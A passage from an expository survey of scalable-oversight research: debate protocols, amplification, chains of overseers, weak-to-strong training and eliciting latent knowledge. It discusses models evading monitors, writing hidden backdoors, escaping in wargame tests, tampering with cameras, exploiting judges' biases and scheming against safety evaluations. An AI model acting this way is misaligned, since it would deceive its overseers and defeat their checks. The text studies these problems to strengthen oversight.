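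4. Otherwise, the doubter picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the process repeats with that subclaim.
5. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover wins if its answer matches the verdict.

The measure in step 3 is called fractional block sensitivity. Suppose a liar has to get enough subclaims wrong to change the conclusion, but can choose at random which ones. The liar tries to keep the probability of error low for every subclaim, so that no single check is likely to expose the lie. If the liar can reduce the highest of these probabilities to 1/50 but no lower, the sensitivity is 50. A standard optimisation theorem shows that the doubter can then choose its checks so that it finds an error with probability at least 1/50, whichever subclaims the liar picked.

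| What the prover claims | Errors needed to change the conclusion | Chance that the best single check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority, with 99 of 99 papers in support | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| A majority, with 66 of 99 papers in support | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 papers in support | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All 1,000 passages of a contract are correct | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
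| One named passage of the 1,000 is wrong | 1 | 100% | 1 |

A prover whose first answer is wrong must give at least one wrong answer in every round, and the doubter picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ each time. A debate of d rounds therefore catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Running a small multiple of ρ^d debates makes the judge almost certain to catch it, whereas checking every claim at the bottom would take q^d judgments. With q = 99 subclaims per round, a sensitivity of at most ρ = 4 and d = 3 rounds, ρ^d is 64 and q^d is 970,299. About 300 debates would then give a 99% chance of catching a lie. An honest prover with a suitable argument never loses, no matter how many times the debate is repeated.

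Brown-Cohen and colleagues' corrected stability condition is equivalent to a limit on this sensitivity, so both protocols suit the same kind of argument. But Li and colleagues' protocol guarantees soundness for each question rather than on average. Its doubter can also follow one fixed procedure against every prover, whereas the right probabilities for an estimator may depend on the prover. This should make training easier, because honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

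The doubter needs to understand the structure of the argument but not whether any subclaim is true, so the judge no longer has to trust that a second model can find mistakes. However, the judge does have to trust the rule that connects the subclaims to the conclusion. For example, if most papers in a field repeat a mistake that reviewers cannot see, the prover can win with a false conclusion by reporting the literature accurately.

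The single-prover protocol for robust computations uses a similar idea, but it needs a complete description of the computation in advance. Here the prover can decide how to split each claim as the debate goes on.

### Why fragile arguments gain nothing

A deduction that needs every one of its N premises has sensitivity N. Splitting the deduction into stages does not lower its sensitivity. If the prover presents 1,000 premises as three levels of ten, the sensitivity is 10 at each level and still 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 overall. If one premise is false, a single debate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. A 99% chance would take about 4,600 debates, so it would be easier to check all 1,000 premises.

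Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if the doubter and judge can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. Suppose every split has sensitivity at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different. Then a protocol that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d judgments. This holds even if the doubter is honest, sees the whole argument at once and can question the prover freely.

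The reason is much the same as for a single prover. A doubter and judge who together check only 100 of 1,000 necessary premises will usually miss one changed verdict.

The bound counts the doubter's checks as well as the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, a person judging a contract with 1,000 passages reads only one, but the doubter first has to predict the verdict on each. That can be worthwhile when the model costs little to run.

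### Should a judge reject fragile arguments?

Li and colleagues think that an argument deserves suspicion if it relies on uncertain human judgments at every step and one wrong judgment would overturn it. Even a person who is 99% reliable about each of 100 necessary premises will probably get at least one wrong if the errors are independent. A judge who rejects such an argument loses little, since even a full check would not have justified much confidence in its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that scientists who combine the results of many studies routinely check for this kind of fragility by testing whether leaving out any one study changes the conclusion.

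However, some important true conclusions may have only fragile arguments, as was mostly the case with the honest physics arguments. The table also shows that it is harder to prove a contract sound than to prove it flawed, because a prover that reports a bad passage needs only that passage, while a prover that reports there are none needs all 1,000. Safety claims usually resemble the second case. If the limit on sensitivity is low, a prover that calls the contract sound will lose even when it is right, so the judge should conclude only that it has not proved its claim. If developers treat the loss as evidence that the claim is false, they will train models not to report good news that they cannot support in the required way.

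A prover can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by supporting each doubtful premise with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The judge and the protocol can't confirm that the evidence is independent by asking more of the same questions, so someone has to establish this in another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that safety then depends on this independence too. If the pieces of evidence share a flaw, the vote may give a false answer that an honest estimator cannot defeat.

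Barnes argues in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary that prover-estimator debate does not solve the original examples, because it excludes any proof that needs all its steps. Barnes had always regarded obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to still accept the honest ones.

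One hope is that honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument if they look for one. Barnes thinks the physics debaters may not have used enough independent evidence. Another hope is a protocol that distinguishes cases where the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one. For example, the proof behind a primality test is fragile, but a debater who understands the mathematics could quickly tell which lemma was false, whereas nobody can tell which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. The lower bound does not rule out such a protocol, because it assumes the doubter knows nothing about a judgment before asking about it. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use what the doubter already knows.

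## Does breaking up the question or chaining overseers avoid the problem?

Debate relies on one model to find another's mistakes. Amplification has no opponent: the overseer splits a hard question among assistants and combines their answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a method by which a person, H, trains a model, X:

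1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers. H asks a fixed number of further subquestions and then answers the original question.
3. A second model studies records of this work and learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers. It then stands in for H, so the process can cover far more questions than a person could handle.
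4. X learns to give in one step the answers that the stand-in and several copies of X reach together.
5. The process repeats with the improved X as the assistant.

At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. X soon learns to copy the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, X learns to answer those too, and so on. Nobody ever has to know the correct answer to a hard question. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the results.

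Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. In one, the task is to find where an item ends up after a fixed rearrangement of up to 64 items is repeated, say, 40 times. H can ask where the item is after 20 repetitions, and then where an item starting from that position ends up after another 20. X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

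However, a short program took the place of H, and every basic question it generated, such as where one repetition moves an item, got the correct answer. The experiment shows that the training works when every split is valid and every basic answer is right. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't test whether people can split real questions this way.

Small errors can also grow. Suppose X answers 0.1% of the simplest questions wrong, and each further level combines two answers from the level below and adds another 0.1 percentage points of error. The error rate could reach 0.3% at the second level and 6.3% at the sixth.

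### A person consulting copies of themselves

The ideal limit of amplification is a person with a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. The machine acts as a copy of the person, and each copy can consult further copies without end. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". If every copy passes the question on unchanged, HCH never produces an answer, so each copy has to do some of the work or ask an easier question.

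With ten levels of people, each working for one day and able to ask the level below ten questions, a single answer could take about 1.1 billion days of work. Nobody knows whether such a group could discover general relativity if none of its members knew calculus at the start. Without a limit on the number of levels, the definition may not determine a single answer. For example, a text so persuasive that everyone who reads it repeats it would satisfy the definition even if it were false.

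Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to judging work instead of producing answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes a version in which a user trains a first model by rating its results. That model then helps the user rate the results of a second, more capable model, which helps with a third. For example, a model that estimates building costs could help a user judge a model that designs railways. Each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps judge. The proposal also assumes that evaluating results is easier than producing them, and people disagree about how often that is true.

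### Which subquestions can the overseer judge?

Christiano and colleagues sketch how someone might use amplification to compare two designs for a city's public transport. The main question splits into usefulness, cost and risk, and each of these splits again. An overseer can judge some of the resulting subquestions much better than others:

| Subquestion | Can the overseer judge the answer? |
|---|---|
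| How long would passengers wait on average? | Yes, by calculation from the timetables |
| What did comparable projects cost? | Yes, from records, if it can tell which projects are comparable |
| How many people will use each system? | Not for years |
| How much should costs now count against costs later? | It has to decide, because this is a value judgment |
| Does either design have a serious risk that nobody has listed? | No, since a search that finds none may have missed it |

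Splitting the difficult subquestions again helps only partly. The forecast of passenger numbers depends on how many people travel now, which someone can count, and on whether present trends will continue. Whether trends will continue is a smaller question than the original forecast, but it is no easier to check, and the comparison of the two designs may depend on it.

Amplification can work even if the question is split imperfectly. Christiano and colleagues point out that X can learn from the group as long as the group does somewhat better than a single copy of X. They also note that organisations of people often outperform individuals, even though their members have conflicting interests, which copies of X would not have. This is a good reason to expect progress but a weaker reason to accept a particular answer, because a group can do better than each of its members and still be wrong about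 the forecast.

### What the overseer needs to know

In amplification, the overseer and its assistants together are more capable than the model they are training, but they may still be unable to judge its work because, as in the earlier hash examples, the model may have information they lack. Arbital calls this the problem of informed oversight. Suppose the task is to produce a picture of a cat with no secret message hidden in it. An overseer that cannot detect hidden messages has to give the same reward to pictures with and without them.

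A model that learns from rewards will choose whatever the overseer rates most highly. This is good enough only if the ratings reflect all the information the model has about its proposal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A plan to tamper with the cameras could look excellent to the overseer even though the model has information that the pictures would be false.

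Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define what a sufficiently informed overseer would be like. Let E stand for our own expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the model's. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the model's if, for every quantity X with a limited range and every suitably simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

In words, whatever we learn about what the overseer and the model believe, our best estimate of X is our best estimate of what the overseer believes about X. If we learn that the overseer assigns a 30% chance to a flood and the model assigns 80%, we should still say 30%. A method of oversight is *universal* if, for any computation, it can produce an overseer whose beliefs dominate that computation's.

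Christiano counts as a computation's beliefs any that a reasonable observer could infer from its behaviour, even if the computation doesn't report them. One example is which positions a chess program treats as lost. *Nuances with ascription universality* therefore describes universality as a form of honesty, in which a system's explicit answers give as much information about its beliefs as any other way of working them out.

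Whether an overseer is universal depends on whose point of view we assess it from. If Bob knows something that Alice does not, a debate with Alice as the judge is not universal from Bob's point of view. The definition also requires only that we *expect* the overseer to be better informed, and we could be wrong. Someone who relies on a universal overseer has to trust that it would have known about any flaw the model knew about, instead of having to trust the model's conclusion.

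### Knowledge that does not come in pieces

Christiano considers three kinds of reasoning that a group of people would have to match. In the easiest case, a model has found rules that fit past data, such as "Bob's eyes twitch when he lies", and draws conclusions from those rules step by step. The group can test the rules against the same data and then follow the steps.

In the second case, the model predicts events in a room by simulating every atom. The simulation may contain all the information about what Alice and Bob are doing, but only in terms of atoms. The group would have to find out which arrangements of atoms correspond to Alice, Bob and their actions.

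Christiano is most worried about methods that work although nobody knows why. His example is a method that predicts whether the stock market will rise by finding a large table of numbers that satisfies certain mathematical conditions and reading off one entry. The group can see from past results that this entry is reliable. But the other entries may also contain information about the world, and the group cannot tell from past results what they mean or whether to trust them. Christiano hopes a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner could work this out, but calls the argument speculative.

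A radiologist who has seen thousands of scans may recognise a tumour without being able to list the features that identify it. A model that has learned from millions of scans may likewise make judgments that don't split into questions people can answer, and it may use patterns they have no words for. They could ask the model to explain itself, but would then have to trust the explanation. Even when a conclusion does split into ordinary questions, the result may be an obfuscated argument, in which no copy can find the false step.

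Giving each person less to read can make the problem worse. Christiano expects that people would have to receive only short, simple inputs, because complicated ones might mislead or manipulate them. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot at once. For example, a reader may need a whole chapter to sense that its narrator is lying.

### Judges who see one step at a time

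An experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020) shows a possible drawback of this restriction. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. For each step, at least four judges estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the evidence, without seeing the review or the other steps. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

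Of the 49 arguments with enough judgments to analyse, 24 were for true claims and 25 for false ones. When judges saw the claims without any argument, they did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 true claims and one false one, but it rejected the other 14 true claims.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose both the passing mark and the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. Under another setting they report, where a step passes if roughly three quarters of its judges rate it above 50%, the method accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. Judges disagreed widely about individual steps, so small changes in the rules had large effects.

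Nine arguments for false claims passed, and in eight of them judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film was about activists at high school. The quotations from Ebert's review called the activists "kids" and "brats", by which he meant immature adults. The whole review made this clear, but the evidence was spread across several thousand characters, and no short quotation could correct the impression. True claims failed for a similar reason, since two paragraphs can make it obvious that a reviewer likes a film without any single sentence saying so.

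Ought suggested using larger arguments and rebuttals that explain what is missing, but had not tested either. These might well help with film reviews, since anyone who reads the whole review can see what the argument left out and add it. An overseer who lacks the relevant concept has no comparable way to find what was left out.

### Chains of overseers

Another way to oversee a much stronger model is through a chain of intermediate ones, where a person checks a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on. Amplification can include such checks. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which a person with access to the current model regularly inspects that model during training.

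A chain works only if every link works, so the arithmetic is the same as for an argument that needs all its premises. If a chain has five links and each works 95% of the time, the chain works about 77% of the time when the links fail independently. That figure rises to 95% if the links always fail together and falls to 75% if no two ever fail together.

Shared mistakes are a much bigger problem when several overseers check the same model as a safeguard. Suppose three overseers each miss a certain flaw 10% of the time. All three will miss it 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they miss it in the same cases. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that supervising models may share the biases of the models they monitor, and recommends using different kinds of oversight instead of just adding more layers.

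A failure early in a chain also affects every later link. If the second link approves an untrustworthy model, that model becomes the overseer at the third link, where the 95% success rate applies only if the overseer is trustworthy.

### How reliable is each link?

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one. They had language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to evade oversight, and gave each model a separate Elo score for each role. Elo scores, which come from chess, turn a difference in points into a chance of winning:

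chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's score − overseer's score) / 400)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one time in eleven. The researchers then compared these scores with the models' general ability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. They used the trends to estimate how well oversight would work if the target model were 400 points ahead in general ability, allowing intermediate overseers wherever these helped:

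| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a secret killer among them by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two models is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot hidden behaviour in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-played crisis | 9.4% |

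The figure for debate is barely better than chance. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability, while debaters did not get better at misleading them. In the code game, general ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer, because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect.

Whether intermediate steps help depends mainly on which side has the advantage when both are equally able. Suppose the overseer would be 400 points ahead in the game in that case, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's score. If the target model is 800 points ahead in general ability, a single overseer has a 9% chance of success. If the gap is divided into two equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is 25%, and with four steps it is 33%. With eight steps it falls to 27%, because the extra chances to fail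 outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

If the evader would be 200 points ahead at equal ability, one step succeeds about 0.3% of the time and two steps less than 0.1%. Engels and colleagues find that, in general, one step is best when the evader has the advantage. For the code game, they find that two steps are best over a certain range of gaps and one step is best beyond it.

These estimates are rough. The researchers measured only single steps and multiplied the results, and they had instructed the evading models to deceive. The calculation also assumes that each success produces a trustworthy overseer for the next step. But finding a backdoor in one program does not make the model that wrote it trustworthy. Someone would still have to retrain or replace that model and then confirm that the fix had worked.

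### A chain compared with a tower of theories

A chain of overseers resembles the sequence of theories S₁, S₂, S₃, ..., in which each theory adds the assumption that the one before it is sound. In both, each step can add power but needs a new premise that the previous stage cannot establish by itself.

The premises in the sequence of theories carry less risk than those in a chain of models. If the original theory S is sound, every later finite stage is too, so all the risk is in S. In a chain of models, any link can fail even if all the earlier ones worked, because training a more capable model can introduce faults that its overseer cannot detect.

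The theories also gain much less power, since no finite number of steps up from Peano arithmetic is enough to prove even that ZFC is consistent. Training has no such limit, so a model may become far more capable in a single step. The larger that step, the less the previous overseer is likely to understand about what it has to approve.

### Training on weak labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation does not require the overseer to check difficult answers. A weak supervisor labels examples as well as it can, and a strong model trains on these labels. The developers hope that the strong model learns the task itself and not the supervisor's mistakes. This is plausible because the strong model may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task is meant.

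Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels and used its predictions, mistakes included, to train a much larger one. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

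(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and a model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly that share on language tasks with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much earlier model. Rewarding the student for making confident predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to judging a model's behaviour. No method worked consistently on all the tasks.

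Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem could be harder. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, but no such text exists for tasks that no human can do.

Later work has mostly tried to explain why a student can do better than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that in earlier theories the student has some advantage: it can represent more patterns, its training favours simpler ones, or its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in a simple type of network the student's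 error can shrink in proportion to the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to about a hundredth. The paper also finds conditions under which the student does not improve on the teacher.

Other results show how much the student still depends on its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the weak model's accuracy and calibration limit the student's, and advises against training too long on weak labels. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), confident errors in the labels do the most harm when the student is given questions unlike those it trained on. An overseer that can label only easy questions would be in this situation when it relied on the student to answer hard ones.

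The researchers could tell that their students had improved because they had the correct answers. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and its student disagrees with it on 25% of them. If the student is right on four fifths of these disagreements, its accuracy is 60 + 20 − 5 = 75%. If it is right on only one fifth, its accuracy is 60 + 5 − 20 = 45%. The number of disagreements is the same in both cases, so without the correct answers it doesn't show whether the student is more or less accurate than its supervisor.

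## What if the overseer's own judgment is the weak premise?

In the guarantees for debate, human answers are the standard of truth. Suppose people would call every clause in a contract fair, even though one is unfair. The claim that every clause is fair then counts as true, and the honest strategy is to defend it. The protocol has worked as designed, because it is meant only to find out efficiently what people would say, so the overseer still has to trust that those answers are right.

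Occasional mistakes in judgment do little harm, because asking more people can correct them. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the question misleads people and each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and asking more people makes this worse. Rewarding debaters for winning gives them a reason to look for such questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for cases where models learn to exploit people's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. An opponent can object, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

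### Two ways for debate to fail

Debate and amplification approximate a much larger computation that would follow every line of argument and have a person answer every question at the end of each. They are therefore safe only if the full computation gives a safe answer, even when carried out slightly imperfectly, and training produces models whose answers at least roughly match those of the full computation.

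The first condition fails when human errors are systematic. Suppose a model proposes a new way to make AI safe, and people judge it too favorably because they want it to work. Following every branch of the debate would then lead to the wrong answer, and perfectly trained debaters would reach the same answer faster.

The second condition can fail even if people judge well. Debaters may keep improving as long as developers train them, so it is hard to tell when they are good enough. A model might also avoid trying the behaviour that training would reward, so that training never reinforces it. AISI's outline of a safety argument based on debate therefore assumes good human input, training that explores enough, and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

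### Letting the doubter overrule people

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of AISI suggested a partial remedy for human error. Irving assumes that people are wrong about at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones:

1. The doubter chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. The rule may mark at most a share ε of them.
2. The two models debate as usual.
3. If the debate reaches a marked question, the doubter can replace the person's answer with any other.

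If both sides have unlimited computing power, the defender can win exactly when it has an argument that still holds when any such share of the answers is wrong. Robustness here allows for mistakes in people's own judgments, whereas the single-prover protocols used it to tolerate false reports of what people would say.

The rule would be far too long to write down, because it needs a verdict on every possible question. A frozen copy of the doubter can replace the rule. The judge asks this copy about each question as it comes up, resets it every time, and uses a random sample to check that it does not mark too many questions. The copy must have worked out its strategy before the debate begins, which could be very hard.

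A more basic difficulty is that the share of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people meet a million different questions in ordinary life and are wrong about 1% of them, or 10,000. Skilled debaters might steer nearly every debate towards those 10,000, and people would then be wrong most of the time even though the 1% figure was accurate. Developers can see which questions the debates reach, but people's everyday record does not show how reliable they are on those questions.

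It is also unclear how to choose ε, since nobody can count errors on questions whose answers are unknown. For some questions, a team of experts with plenty of time could give better answers, and comparing these with the original answers would provide a rough estimate of the error. Developers could instead raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it a little. They would then know how much error they can guard against while keeping the method useful, but they still wouldn't know how much error there is.

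The remedy can also make true claims lose. If the doubter chooses its rule after hearing the question, it can mark every question involving, say, one unusual drug. Those questions are a tiny share of all the questions people might answer, but a claim about the drug may depend entirely on them.

### Learning where a theory stops applying

People are probably least reliable on questions unlike any they have met before. The computer engineer Wei Dai worries that debate will lead judges to such questions, by accident or because a debater wants to confuse them. People handle unfamiliar questions by philosophical reasoning, which is slow. Dai also points out that formal theories meant to settle philosophical problems have often looked good at first but turned out to be flawed.

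Irving replied that a flawed theory can still be useful. Newtonian physics is wrong, but it works over a large domain. Dai objected that an AI that answered every physics question with Newton's theory would be disastrous, especially if an adversary could exploit its mistakes.

Irving then described how an overseer might manage with a flawed theory. Suppose people know only Newton's theory, and a model has discovered relativity but cannot justify it to them. People still know the range of speeds at which they have tested Newton's theory. The model may be able to convince them that a question falls outside this range, which is much easier than convincing them of relativity. They can then answer "we don't know" instead of giving Newton's answer.

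For example, at a tenth of the speed of light, Newton's formula for kinetic energy gives a result less than 1% too low. At nine tenths, the true energy is more than three times what the formula gives. An overseer who had tested the formula only up to a tenth could not calculate the correct energy at nine tenths, but could see that the tests did not cover that speed. A theory's limits can also appear long before its replacement does. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, but Einstein did not explain why until 1915.

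Under this plan, the model knows the better theory but people cannot use it. Irving accepts that this is tolerable only if imperfect answers are good enough, which they might not be in a contest against other AIs that act on the better theory.

The overseer also has to know which quantity marks the limit. A physicist who had recorded masses and distances in every test, but not speeds, might think an object moving at nine tenths of the speed of light was an ordinary case. When people judge whether an action is right or an argument is convincing, nobody knows what corresponds to speed. Dai thinks even decision theory, the study of rational choice, is in a much more confusing state than the comparison with physics suggests.

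### What the model knows and nobody can check

Irving's plan requires a model that reports when people can't reliably judge a question. Paul Christiano has described why it may be hard to train one. He calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would provide it anyway. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible because people can wait and see, but what she is thinking may not be. The same difference exists between what a bank statement shows and how much money someone has, and between whether an argument is convincing and whether it is correct.

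A model may need inaccessible information to predict accessible information. For example, it might predict what Alice says by working out what she thinks, without learning to describe her thoughts. Christiano doubts that amplification or debate can be a complete solution, mainly because they would fail to draw out some knowledge of this kind.

In the previous section's example of tampered cameras, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the cameras guard a diamond in a vault. The developers give the prediction model a second part, the reporter, which uses the model's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer. This training could produce a *direct translator*, which puts what the prediction model has worked out into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person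 would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What a person concludes from the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond is there | "There" | "There" |
| A thief takes the diamond in view of the camera | It is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera with a photograph | It is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
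| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake image | It is there | "Gone" | "There" |

If the training examples are all like the first three rows, both reporters get full marks. If people label even one example wrongly, the human simulator does better, because it copies the mistake.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. An honest model can therefore be mistaken. They prove two results about models that earn the highest possible reward in training:

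- If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every such model is dishonest, because it has to repeat the mistakes.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that reports what the evaluator would believe.

The second result holds because both kinds of model give the same answers in training, so the rewards do not favour either. In their example, an engineer correctly labels programs as working or faulty. A model trained on these labels might learn to recognise faulty programs, or to predict the engineer's label. The two models give different answers only when a program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

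The theorem does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. It applies to training methods that choose between models only by performance, so it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals. Training might also happen to favour honesty because, as Christiano notes, a model that first works out the truth and then decides what to say does more work than one that just reports the truth. However, "say what the trainer will approve of" may be a simpler rule to learn than how to translate everything the model knows into human concepts. Friedl and colleagues leave out the difficulty of translation by assuming that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

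*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to avoid the human simulator by training a model under evaluators of varying quality. After training, the developers ask the model for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This might work if the model learns what improvements in evaluation have in common at every level of quality. But the ideal evaluator is better than any in training, so nobody can check whether the model has extended the pattern correctly.

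Some evidence about current models is encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from many of its responses. For the best models, a single stated probability gives over 90% of the predictive performance of this inferred belief, so their stated beliefs fit well with the rest of their behavior. But this only compares a model's outputs with each other, so a model that consistently gave the overseer's view would also do well.

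### Ten papers that share an assumption

Some AI companies plan to have AI agents research whether the next, more capable model is safe. People would combine the results into an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

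Their main reason is that much of the work requires judgments that have no clear standard and that people make badly. For example, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a small, safe model shows about a powerful one. Training on human approval doesn't correct mistakes that reviewers miss, and agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

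Science usually recovers from bad judgment because later results expose it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travels through a substance called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this kind of recovery may not be possible in alignment, because the result that exposes the bad judgment could be a dangerous model already in use.

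The overall estimate can be wrong even if every study estimates its own uncertainty correctly. In one example, agents write ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%. If the theory is right, each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result when the model is safe and a 40% chance when it is scheming. Ten reassuring papers are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely if the model is safe, which lowers the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the model is scheming. The same ten papers then leave the probability of scheming at about 9%, and a hundred more reassuring papers based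 on the theory would barely reduce it.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlations: the agents share weights and training, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods and concepts. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal these correlations. If someone tosses two coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Correlations can also appear suddenly, for instance when a new model learns to interfere with its own training and every study that had ruled this out fails at once.

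Debate and amplification do not yet deal with this. Splitting a question helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but someone must still combine the answers. The protocols mostly assume a simple rule for combining them, but here each answer is a probability, and the right rule depends on how the errors are related. For example, the sensitivity protocol lets the judge accept a majority of studies as evidence only if everyone has already agreed that a majority is enough.

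Reading only the most important papers would simplify the correlations, but the overseer would have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to write a few new studies from which another agent can predict the conclusions of all the rest. People would have much less to read, but this would not remove a false assumption behind the whole collection, because new studies that share it would probably predict the other conclusions very well.

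### Trusting results instead of arguments

An overseer who cannot judge the argument may still have evidence about its source. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger takes encouragement from science, which regularly reaches truths that nobody knew before. Hubinger describes four ways in which this happens, each with a counterpart in AI training:

| In science | In AI training | When it gives little assurance |
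|---|---|---|
| Ideas solve practical problems or predict experiments | Rewarding results | No test exists, or the result comes too late |
| Researchers review one another's work | Rewarding what a judge approves of, as in debate | The reviewers share a bias |
| People who care about a problem work on it for years and share what they find | Letting a model think for longer, then training it on its conclusions | The model reasons badly or in bad faith |
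| Investors back ideas before the results are in | Rewarding ideas that change a model's forecasts | Nothing ever settles the forecast |

Hubinger is sceptical of peer review because whole fields have learned to produce publishable results that later researchers could not repeat. He thinks most good science comes from people who want to solve the problem rather than write papers that reviewers will like. This complicates the comparison with AI, since the model's good faith is one of the things an overseer wants to establish.

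Philosophers have studied the overseer's position as the problem of a novice who must choose between two experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, signs of bias, and their track records. A novice cannot judge most of an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other cannot. Goldman considers this a reasonable but not conclusive sign of greater expertise, because a skilled debater can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to appear more expert than real experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

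Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and a novice starts with no idea of the answer. If the expert says "yes", the probability of "yes" rises to 80%. If a second, equally good expert whose errors are independent also says "yes", it rises to 94%. But Goldman proves that a second opinion adds nothing if the person giving it is equally likely to agree with the first expert whether that expert is right or wrong. The probability then stays at 80%, however many such people agree.

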